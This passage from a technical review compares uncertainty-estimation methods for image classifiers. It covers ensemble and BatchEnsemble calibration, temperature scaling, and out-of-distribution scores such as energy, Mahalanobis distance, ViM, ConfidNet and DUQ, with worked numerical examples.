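| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration worsened with stronger corruption for every method, and the ensemble held up best. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 came mostly from the severe corruptions, since MC dropout did equally well at the median. Last-layer dropout was no better than an ordinary network on the same dataset, perhaps because every pass uses the same features. Good calibration on clean images usually didn't carry over to corrupted ones. On MNIST, a variational Bayesian network did best, but it was hard to get working on larger datasets.

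Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble did better only because it was bigger. A single network with twice as many filters per layer was no better calibrated than the original under medium or strong corruption. But doubling the width of a network only roughly quadruples its weights, and the ensemble had ten times as many as the original. The check is therefore only weak evidence against the later finding by Abe and colleagues that one wide network can match an ensemble.

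### Does BatchEnsemble behave like an ensemble?

BatchEnsemble, whose members share one set of weights and differ only in small scaling vectors, is meant to provide an ensemble's benefits with far fewer computing resources. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs. They compared a single network, MC dropout with four passes, a deep ensemble of four and a BatchEnsemble of four, running each with five random seeds. Each cell in the table gives the result on clean images, then on images with the strongest corruption.

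| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% / 55.8% | 0.237 / 2.545 | 0.034 / 0.323 | – |
| MC dropout | 93.6% / 57.8% | 0.210 / 2.054 | 0.021 / 0.251 | 0.022 / 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% / 57.5% | 0.152 / 1.682 | 0.007 / 0.206 | 0.037 / 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% / 54.7% | 0.230 / 2.357 | 0.032 / 0.308 | 0.002 / 0.008 |

BatchEnsemble was barely better calibrated than one network. MC dropout reduced ECE about half as much as the deep ensemble did on clean images and slightly more than half as much on corrupted ones. But even the deep ensemble was badly calibrated under strong corruption. It classified only 57.5% of those images correctly, and if its calibration errors were all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 78%.

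The results were similar when Zamyatin and colleagues used the maximum softmax probability to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers. The deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.893 for a single network, 0.888 for BatchEnsemble and 0.884 for MC dropout.

BatchEnsemble's mutual information was close to zero throughout, which suggests its members were nearly identical. To check this, Zamyatin and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST. The BatchEnsemble members almost always predicted the same label, and their weight vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Separately trained networks differed much more in both their predictions and the direction of their weights.

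They also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings available to separate networks. But the same is true of any method that shares weights, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. BatchEnsemble also saved little training time, because every member processed every image. It took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network.

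These results conflict with those of Thuy and Benoit, who found BatchEnsemble as good as a deep ensemble at classifying industrial parts. BatchEnsemble's NLL was 0.050, against 0.044 for the deep ensemble and 0.105 for a single network. On parts that were absent from the training set, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed about as much as separately trained networks did. The two studies conflict on likelihood and member disagreement, but they can't be compared directly on calibration because Thuy and Benoit did not report ECE.

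The number of members doesn't explain the conflict, because Thuy and Benoit's BatchEnsemble had almost the same NLL with four members as with eight. Their task was easier, with only five classes, and they trained for 300 epochs with tuned settings. They also started the scaling vectors at random values of +1 and −1, which flips the signs of about half the shared weights in each member. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the starting values from a Gaussian with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which flips only about 4% of the signs, so their members started out much more alike. The difference in starting values is the most promising explanation, since BatchEnsemble's inventors had noted that random signs often produce more varied members, but neither study tested it separately.

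Zamyatin and colleagues attribute a similar conflict with the original BatchEnsemble paper to that paper's wider networks and longer training (250 epochs or more). The industrial result came from a tiny LeNet, so network size can't explain it, but longer training might.

Outside vision, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on tabular and time-series data. But on shifted housing data, the variance between its members was 0.073, compared with 0.386 for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble can therefore predict about as well as a deep ensemble while its members disagree much less, so users who need that disagreement should measure it directly.

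### Temperature scaling

Much of a network's miscalibration can disappear with a single extra number. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the network less confident and one below 1 makes it more confident, but neither changes the predicted class. For example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.67 at T = 1, 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5. The usual way to choose T is to minimise the NLL on held-out images while keeping the network's weights fixed.

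Suppose a two-class network always gives its top class a logit 3 higher than the other class's. Its confidence is then 0.953 on every image. If it is right on 80% of the held-out images, the NLL is lowest when the confidence is 0.8, which requires a logit difference of ln 4 = 1.386. The best temperature is therefore 3 / 1.386 = 2.16.

Suppose the images become blurry and accuracy falls to 60%, while the logit difference stays at 3. The scaled network still gives a probability of 0.8, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, compared with 35 without scaling. Temperature scaling helps, but it can't adjust to a change that was absent from the held-out images. In the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues, the scaled network was likewise well calibrated under mild corruption and much worse calibrated under strong corruption.

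Since the correction takes little computation, a fair comparison should apply it to every method, as Ashukha and colleagues recommended for log-likelihood. Ovadia and colleagues scaled only the single network and compared it with unscaled ensembles. The scaled network's lower-quartile ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 was 0.022, against 0.031 for the ensemble. The ensemble's advantage under strong corruption is more convincing because the network it beat had already been scaled.

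Calibration comparisons can be unfair when only some of the methods use temperature scaling. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.010 for its own model and between 0.044 and 0.102 for the baselines. Its model has temperature scaling built in, but the paper also lists temperature scaling as one of the ten baselines. Unless the other baselines had the same correction, the gap can't be attributed to the rest of the model's design.

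### When averaging makes an ensemble underconfident

Calibrating each network before averaging them can still leave the ensemble badly calibrated, even if each network's calibration is perfect. Suppose three networks choose between two classes. Each is right on 80% of images, always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.8, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. The ensemble's predictions then fall into two groups, those where all three networks agree and those where one differs from the other two.

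| Votes | Share of images | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 98.5% |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.60 | 80.0% |

The ensemble is right on 89.6% of images, but its average confidence is only 70.4%. Agreement between independent networks is strong evidence that they are right, but averaging does not account for it. When all three networks are 80% confident in the same answer, the average is still 80%. Members of real ensembles share many of their mistakes, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is usually smaller.

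Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive a general rule for two classes. Let y be 1 or 0 depending on the true class, and let p be the predicted probability that y = 1. They define the deviation from calibration as

DC(p) = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the squared error to expect if the probabilities were correct. DC is zero for a calibrated network, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an average p̄ of several networks, the rule is

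DC(p̄) = average DC of the members − 2 · E[variance between members]

In the example, every member has a DC of zero and the ensemble has a DC of −0.077. Any disagreement between calibrated members therefore makes their average underconfident. If the members are overconfident, the same subtraction moves the ensemble closer to calibration. Early studies mostly used overconfident networks, which helps explain why ensembles gained a reputation for good calibration.

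Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect with ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 1.17 | 9.8% |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 0.782 | 5.9% |
| One network, scaled | 70.8% | 1.07 | 2.1% |
| Ensemble of scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.859 | 13.2% |
| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 0.770 | 3.4% |

Scaling the networks before averaging more than doubled the ensemble's ECE, whereas scaling the averaged prediction reduced it. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also recommends calibrating the ensemble's own prediction, and supports this with theory and tests on CIFAR-100.

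Gillis and Trappenberg write that the ensemble's advantage narrows with calibrated networks, and the table shows that it narrows mainly in ECE. With scaling, a single network had a lower ECE than the ensemble, but the ensemble kept its higher accuracy and most of its lead in NLL, which fell from 0.39 to 0.30.

Modern training methods can make the problem worse. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, tends to produce underconfident networks. With mixup on CIFAR-100, averaging MC dropout's predictions raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.9% to 9.1%.

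The best order for scaling and averaging may be different when the images shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied eight tasks with realistic changes, such as new scanners, new locations and different tissue stains. For ensembles of three networks, scaling after averaging usually gave better calibration on familiar images, but scaling before averaging was better on shifted ones. This is probably because averaging calibrated networks makes the ensemble underconfident while the shift makes it overconfident, so the two errors partly cancel.

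### Large pretrained models

Some newer vision models are underconfident, contrary to the usual assumption that vision networks are overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports this for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, so most of ConvNeXt's extra miscalibration was easy to correct.

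As corruption increased, the newer models' accuracy fell, but so did their ECE, because they were underconfident on clean images. For example, a model that is 80% confident and 90% accurate becomes perfectly calibrated if corruption lowers its accuracy to 80% without changing its confidence. Temperature scaling on clean images removes this underconfidence. For EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.034 at the strongest corruption.

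Hekler and colleagues did not establish why the newer models were underconfident. Pretraining on a larger image collection can't be the whole explanation, because the older transformer was also pretrained that way. The pattern also changed after they fine-tuned models on photographs of skin lesions, where calibration error again rose with classification error. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model's calibration on ImageNet will stay the same after fine-tuning for a medical task.

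Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from four large pretrained vision models (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE) were better calibrated overall than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Based on a further test, they attributed this to the pretraining rather than the models' size. Ensembling the fine-tuned classifiers improved calibration further. Including some unrelated photographs of textures when fitting the temperature also improved the calibration of single networks on shifted images, but it often made the calibration of ensembles worse.

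Results were worse on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of each of 16 image encoders, including two from the DINOv3 family. On four clean datasets, the average ECE was below 0.04. Under the heaviest artificial cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 15% and the encoders' ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. The encoders' ECE ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud, and encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

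Neither temperature scaling nor ensembling fixed this. But each of Lehmann and colleagues' ensembles consisted of five linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder. A regularised linear classifier has a single best solution, so training with different seeds gives nearly the same classifier, and the features stay the same. The result is a reason for caution about low-compute ensembles on frozen models, but it is little evidence about ensembles of separately fine-tuned networks, which did help in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues.

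### Good calibration does not mean good ranking

Ovadia et al. and Lehmann et al. point out that a model can be calibrated without being informative. After scaling, the two-class network in the temperature example is calibrated but uninformative, because its confidence on every image is 0.8, its average accuracy.

Compare it with a second network that is also right on 80% of images but reports 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.90 whenever it is wrong. The Brier score helps to explain the difference. If one treats confidence as a forecast of whether the prediction is correct, the score splits into three parts:

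Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both networks. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, so higher is better.

| Measure | Always 0.80 | 0.99 if right, 0.90 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.188 |
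| Reliability | 0 | 0.162 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.160 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| AUROC for failure detection | 0.5 | 1 |
| Error rate with 80% of images accepted | 20% | 0% |

The two networks have almost equal Brier scores, but a calibration curve fitted on held-out images could improve only the second, by mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0. The first network gives every image the same score, so a curve could not separate its correct predictions from its errors.

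Real methods show milder versions of this. In Ovadia and colleagues' results on corrupted ImageNet, MC dropout had less than half the median ECE of a single network (0.043 against 0.102) but a slightly worse median Brier score for the class probabilities (0.754 against 0.733).

Temperature scaling has little effect on the ranking. With two classes it never changes the order of the images, because a larger logit difference always gives a higher confidence. With more classes the order can change. For example, at T = 1 an image with logits of 3, 2.5 and −5 has an MSP of 0.62, and one with logits of 2, 1 and 1 has an MSP of 0.58. At T = 0.5 the MSPs are 0.73 and 0.79, so the second image ranks higher. A study of failure detection should therefore state which temperature it used, even if it reports only AUROC or AURC.

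## What can be read from one forward pass of a trained network?

An uncertainty score used only to rank images can be any number a trained network computes while making its prediction, whether or not it is a probability, as long as it tends to differ between the images a user wants to accept and those the user wants to reject. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) divides such scores into head-side scores, which use the logits or softmax probabilities, and feature-side scores, which use the penultimate features. Researchers designed most of them for out-of-distribution detection, so how well they find errors on familiar images has to be tested separately.

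### Scores from the logits

Softmax entropy depends on the probabilities of all classes, while maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the largest. Probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 nats. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither score.

The maximum logit, maxₖ zₖ, keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) for datasets such as ImageNet, where many similar classes split the probability between them. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives two similar breeds a logit of 10 each and a third class 0, while an unfamiliar object gives logits of 3, 0 and 0. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.50 for the dog and 0.91 for the unfamiliar object, so MSP wrongly ranks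 the dog as more likely to be out-of-distribution. The maximum logits, 10 and 3, rank them correctly. The dog's low MSP is still useful for failure detection, because the network may well have picked the wrong breed.

The energy score, E = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), combines all the logits, and familiar images should have low energy. The largest logit dominates the sum, so −E always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus ln K, where K is the number of classes. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive its relation to MSP:

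ln MSP = E + maxₖ zₖ

Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so the two terms partly cancel and MSP loses information. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have the same softmax probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but their energies are −2.41 and −12.41. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

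They also argue that energy tracks how probable an image is under the training distribution, because training lowers the energy of the training images. The cross-entropy loss doesn't enforce this, since adding 5 to every logit for an image would lower its energy by 5 without changing its loss. Energy is a useful signal only to the extent that ordinary training happens to give familiar images larger logits.

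### Two images with the same logits

Suppose a network has just two penultimate features, h₁ and h₂, and three classes with these logits:

- Class A: 4h₁ − 8
- Class B: 0
- Class C: −4h₁ − 8

Each class has four training images. The class A images have features (3, 0.5), (3, −0.5), (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5), so their mean is (4, 0). Classes B and C have the same pattern around (0, 0) and (−4, 0). The second feature varies a little within each class but doesn't help tell the classes apart, so the final layer gives it no weight.

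Two new images have features (2.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 3). Both get logits of 2, 0 and −18, so the network assigns both to class A with an MSP of 0.88. Any other score computed from the logits, such as entropy, maximum logit or energy, is also the same for both images. But the first image's features are close to those of the class A training images, while the second's are far from those of every training image.

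Real networks have many such unused directions. The final layer of ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, which leaves at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that used these directions to make images that were unlike any training image but still classified with high confidence. MSP loses more information by reducing all the logits to one number. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) calculates that MSP is locally insensitive to 767 of the 768 feature directions in a vision transformer.

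### Length and distance in feature space

The feature norm is the length of the feature vector, ‖h‖. A longer vector in the same direction gives larger logits and, when the prediction is right, usually a lower loss. Training therefore tends to lengthen the feature vectors of familiar images, as *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains. An unfamiliar image may activate fewer of the patterns the network has learned to detect and so have a shorter vector.

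In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) proposed a negative-aware norm that also accounts for inactive units. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) gives the formula as the sum of the absolute activations divided by the number of non-zero activations. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both sum to 4, but their negative-aware norms are 4 and 1.

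The ordinary norm fails in the two-dimensional example because the image far from the training data has the longer vector (3.91 against 2.55) and so appears more familiar. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, also deny that unfamiliar images have shorter vectors in general, and note that the evidence for that pattern comes mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from a class mean, relative to how much features normally vary in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a mean μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix S shared by all classes. The uncertainty score is the squared distance to the nearest mean:

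M = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

In the example, the variance within a class is 1 for h₁ and 0.25 for h₂, so a step of one unit along h₁ adds 1 to the squared distance, and the same step along h₂ adds 4.

| Features | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0.5) | 3.25 | 7.25 | 2 |
| (2.5, 3) | 38.25 | 42.25 | 2 |

The difference between the logits of A and B equals half the difference between the two distances. Softmax therefore reflects how much nearer an image is to A than to B, while the Mahalanobis distance also shows that the second image is far from both.

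This match is exact when the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, because Bayes' rule then gives class probabilities in softmax form. Lee and colleagues use this to justify the score, but the features of a softmax classifier need not be Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that real features failed a statistical test for Gaussian distributions.

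Müller and Hein found that the lengths (norms) of feature vectors in SwinV2, a vision transformer, varied far more than the Gaussian model allows, both within and between classes. As a result, images with long vectors got large Mahalanobis distances whether they were familiar or not, and unfamiliar images with short vectors went undetected. Plain black or single-colour images are an extreme case because they often activate the network only weakly.

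Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means and covariance. In SwinV2, a measure of how much the classes' variances differ from the shared variance then fell from 0.26 to 0.12. In another vision transformer, where the original distance already worked well, the measure was 0.05 with or without the change.

Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by using the distance to the k-th nearest training image:

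rₖ = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖, with u = h / ‖h‖

Here u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest of the normalised training features. A large rₖ means that few training images have similar features. Since all the vectors have length 1, the distance depends only on the angle between them. Without normalisation, familiar images with long vectors can be far apart, which makes them look unusual. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell by 61 percentage points when the features were normalised. The chosen k was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

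### The residual outside the main directions

Training features usually vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Wang and colleagues find these directions by principal component analysis, after shifting the origin to remove the final layer's bias as far as possible. They then split an image's feature vector into a part along these directions and a residual r. A large residual means the image has a combination of features that was rare in training.

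The residual says nothing about which class an image resembles, so ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines it with the logits. It treats α‖r‖ as the logit of an additional "unfamiliar" class and computes that class's softmax probability:

ViM = exp(α‖r‖) / (Σₖ exp(zₖ) + exp(α‖r‖))

The constant α is the average maximum logit on training images divided by their average residual length, which puts residual lengths on the same scale as the maximum logits. ViM ranks images in the same order as α‖r‖ + E, so it is the energy score with a penalty for unusual features.

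In the two-dimensional example, the training features vary mainly along h₁, so the residual is h₂. The average maximum logit is 5.33 and the average residual length is 0.5, which gives α = 10.67.

| Score | (2.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Energy | −2.13 | −2.13 |
| Feature norm | 2.55 | 3.91 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 3.25 | 38.25 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (k = 1) | 0.03 | 0.41 |
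| Residual length | 0.5 | 3 |
| ViM, as α‖r‖ + E | 3.2 | 29.9 |

### Scores from several layers

A classifier's later layers can discard details that don't help separate its classes, such as fine texture or sensor noise, but earlier layers may still contain them. Lee and colleagues therefore compute a Mahalanobis distance at several layers, after averaging each channel over all positions in the image, and add the distances with learned weights. In one test, they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. The detector rejected 54.5% of SVHN house numbers when it used only the final features and 91.5% when it used all the layers.

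A logistic regression sets the weights by learning to separate familiar images from examples the detector should reject. These examples may not resemble the unfamiliar images encountered in use, although Lee and colleagues report that the method kept its performance when they tuned it with training images alone. The full method also shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which raised the rejection rate to 96.4%. This step requires a gradient and another run of the network, so the full method takes more than one forward pass.

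Other methods use intermediate layers differently. The block selection method reads the feature norm from a single block. It makes artificial outliers from the training images and chooses the block with the largest ratio of real-image norm to outlier norm. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) combines Mahalanobis distances with normalised features from several scales.

### Learning a score from the network's mistakes

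Unlike these formulas, a learned score uses information about which images the classifier gets wrong. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known example, ConfidNet, for failure detection. ConfidNet is a small additional network, or head, that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class.

If a classifier gives a wrong class a probability of 0.8, its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.8, but the probability of the true class is at most 0.2. With K classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the prediction is right, and one below 1/K guarantees that it is wrong. Between these values, the prediction may be right or wrong. For example, with three classes and a true-class probability of 0.4, the prediction is right if the other classes have 0.3 each, but wrong if one of them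 has 0.5.

The true class is unknown at test time, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability from the image:

1. Train the classifier as usual and freeze it.
2. Run the labelled training images through it and record the probability p of each true class.
3. Attach five fully connected layers to the penultimate features, ending in an output c between 0 and 1.
4. Train these layers to minimise the average of (c − p)².
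5. Optionally, copy the layers that compute the features and fine-tune the copy together with the head.

The copy is necessary because changing the original layers would change the classifier's predictions. Fine-tuning modestly raised the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, from 43.9% to 45.9% with a small convolutional network on MNIST and from 72.7% to 73.7% on CIFAR-100. But each image must then go through two sets of feature layers, which nearly doubles the computation. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on ConfidNet, found no benefit from making the head deeper.

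One could instead train the head to predict whether the classifier is right. When Corbière and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 49.9% to 48.0%. They suggest that the true-class probability provides finer information, which matters because accurate classifiers make few training errors for the head to learn from.

Using held-out images doesn't necessarily solve this shortage of errors. Training the head on a held-out tenth of the MNIST data lowered the area for the simplest network from 57.3% to 33.4%, because the network misclassified so few of those images. On CIFAR-100 the area rose slightly, from 73.7% to 73.9%. The classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of the held-out ones, so it made about 2,000 errors on 45,000 training images and 1,700 on 5,000 held-out images. The smaller set therefore had almost as many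 errors to learn from.

ConfidNet's target separates right from wrong predictions very well, but the head has to estimate it from features that may have caused the mistake. The head is also not trained on unfamiliar images, so its training doesn't constrain its output on them.

### What the scores need and store

All these scores need some held-out familiar images to set a threshold. The table lists what else each one needs, with storage calculated for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at four bytes per number.

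| Score | Data for fitting | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, maximum logit, energy | None | None |
| Feature norm | None | None |
| Mahalanobis, final features | Labelled training images | 25 MB |
| Nearest neighbour | Training images, no labels | 10.5 GB |
| ViM | Training images, no labels | Up to 17 MB |
| ConfidNet | Labelled training images | The head, plus 94 MB if fine-tuned |

Mahalanobis scoring stores 1,000 class means and a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. Nearest-neighbour scoring stores the features of all 1.28 million training images, but Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of them, which takes only 105 MB, worked about as well. In their tests, processing an image took 7.0 milliseconds with MSP, 10.3 with the full nearest-neighbour search and 7.0 with the 1% sample. Mahalanobis scoring took 35.8 milliseconds, so a method that uses a single forward pass can still add substantial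 time.

Fitting can be difficult when a downloaded model's training data are private. An engineer can use other familiar images, but the means or neighbours will then describe those images instead of the training set.

### Can distance replace disagreement?

Feature-side scores can compete with a deep ensemble if distance from familiar features is a good substitute for disagreement between networks. For this to hold, unfamiliar images must have features far from those of the training images, an assumption that Sun and colleagues say underlies all distance-based methods. Networks that fit the training data equally well must also disagree more about images whose features are that far away.

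The two-dimensional example shows why this is plausible. Because h₂ is never more than 0.5 from zero in training, the training data barely constrain its weight. Suppose one network adds h₂ to the logit of class A and another subtracts it, and both classify every training image correctly. For the nearby image at (2.5, 0.5), the probability of class A is 0.92 under the first network and 0.82 under the second. For the distant image at (2.5, 3), the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.27, so the networks predict different classes.

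In linear regression, the connection is exact. Let H be a matrix with one row of features per training image, and let σ² be the variance of the noise in the training targets. If one refits the model with new noise many times, without a constant term, the variance of its prediction at h is

σ² hᵀ(HᵀH)⁻¹h

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin, apart from a constant factor. It is 0.13σ² for the nearby image and 3.04σ² for the distant one.

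Each member of a deep ensemble learns its own features, so an image that is far from the training data in one network may be close to it in another. Disagreement between members also depends on the class boundaries. Near a boundary, a slight difference between networks can change the predicted label, so members can disagree even on an image that is close to the training data.

### When distance gives the wrong answer

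If a network maps two different images to the same features, every score computed from those features is the same for both, whichever distance measure is used. A classifier that separates apes from bears only by the shape of the face could give a statue with an ape's face almost the same features as a real ape.

Ordinary training encourages some loss of this kind. *MahaVar* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which long training shrinks the features of each class towards their mean. The features of unfamiliar images don't necessarily collapse too, and studies disagree about how collapse affects OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* found that a loss term that forces classes into tight clusters made detection worse, while Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite work by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse improved it. Both results are possible, because tight clusters make an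 outlier between them easier to notice but don't help if the outlier lands inside one. Earlier layers may preserve the missing information, and some training methods try to keep different images apart in feature space.

Distance can also fail without any loss of information, when a misclassified image looks typical of the wrong class. If a third image in the example has features (4, 0) and true class B, it lies exactly at the mean of class A, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero and its MSP is 0.9997. The bear mistaken for an ape in Jaeger and colleagues' example could produce this result.

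A distance score can also make the opposite mistake and raise a false alarm. The features of a correctly classified ape of a new breed may be far from all the training features, so the score would send the image to a person unnecessarily. An ensemble could avoid this if all its members classified the ape correctly. It could also catch the misclassified bear if some members had learned features that separate the bear from the apes.

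## Can a network be trained so that one pass replaces an ensemble?

Ordinary training shapes a network's features only to separate the known classes, so an unfamiliar image can have features similar to those of familiar images. Some of the designs below train the network so that distances between features reflect differences between images, while others train it to output a measure of its own uncertainty.

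### Feature collapse and two remedies

In feature collapse, a network gives unfamiliar images nearly the same features as familiar ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* and illustrated the cause with a toy problem. Each example is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a bell curve around zero, and the label depends almost entirely on the sign of x₁. The best classifier ignores x₂, so it treats (1, 1000) the same as (1, 0). Ignoring x₂ is right if it measures the temperature on a distant planet, but if it is a medical measurement, the classifier should flag a value of 1,000. The labels don't indicate which case applies, and forcing a network to keep track of x₂ may reduce accuracy.

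To prevent collapse, the designs aim for features h that satisfy

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

for every pair of images, where d is the distance between the images and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps different images apart. The upper bound stops small changes in the pixels from causing large changes in the features.

A gradient penalty works through the loss. For each training image, the program measures how steeply an output s changes with the pixels, and adds to the loss

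λ · (‖∇ₓ s(x)‖² − 1)²

This two-sided penalty grows when the gradient's length moves above or below 1. A one-sided penalty, which grows only above 1, would be zero for a network that gives every image the same output. But the two-sided version doesn't rule out collapse either, because the function s = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere and still ignores x₂. Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that their explanation of why the penalty helps is speculative.

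Spectral normalisation limits the weights directly. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. At every training step, the program estimates this norm for each weight matrix and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen limit. The method suits residual networks such as ResNet, whose blocks add a correction g(x) to their input x. Suppose two inputs are a distance d apart and their corrections differ by at most αd. The block's outputs are then between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. A block with α below 1 therefore can't give two different inputs the same output.

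This guarantee is loose. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, a distance can shrink to a thousandth or grow 58-fold. Most networks also end with far fewer numbers than the image had pixels, so they must discard some information. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) concedes that strictly preserving distance is impossible and probably undesirable. It is also unclear which distance between images to preserve, since shifting a photograph of an ape slightly to one side can change more pixels than swapping the ape's face for a bear's.

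### DUQ: distance to a class centroid

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the design of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax layer with one reference point per class, called a centroid.

1. A network turns the image into a feature vector f(x).
2. For each class c, a learned matrix W_c converts f(x) into a vector of n numbers.
3. The class score falls with the distance from that vector to the centroid e_c: K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).
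4. The network predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score as its confidence.

The experiments used σ = 0.1, so an average squared difference of 0.01 per entry gives a score of 0.61, and a difference of 0.09 gives a score of 0.01. An image far from every centroid can score close to zero for all classes because the scores don't have to sum to one, as softmax scores do. Each centroid is a moving average over the images of its class. Training pulls each image towards its own centroid and away from the others, and applies the gradient penalty to the sum of the class scores.

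The 2020 paper tested how well the scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images. FashionMNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Familiar / unfamiliar images (AUROC) | One softmax network | DUQ | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.843 | 0.955 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.906 | 0.927 | 0.933 |

On FashionMNIST, DUQ scored 0.948 even without the gradient penalty, so the distance-based output accounts for nearly all of its lead. The penalty mattered much more on CIFAR-10, where removing it lowered DUQ's AUROC to 0.861, below that of an ordinary network, but raised its accuracy from 93.2% to 94.2%. The ensemble was more accurate than either version, at 95.2%.

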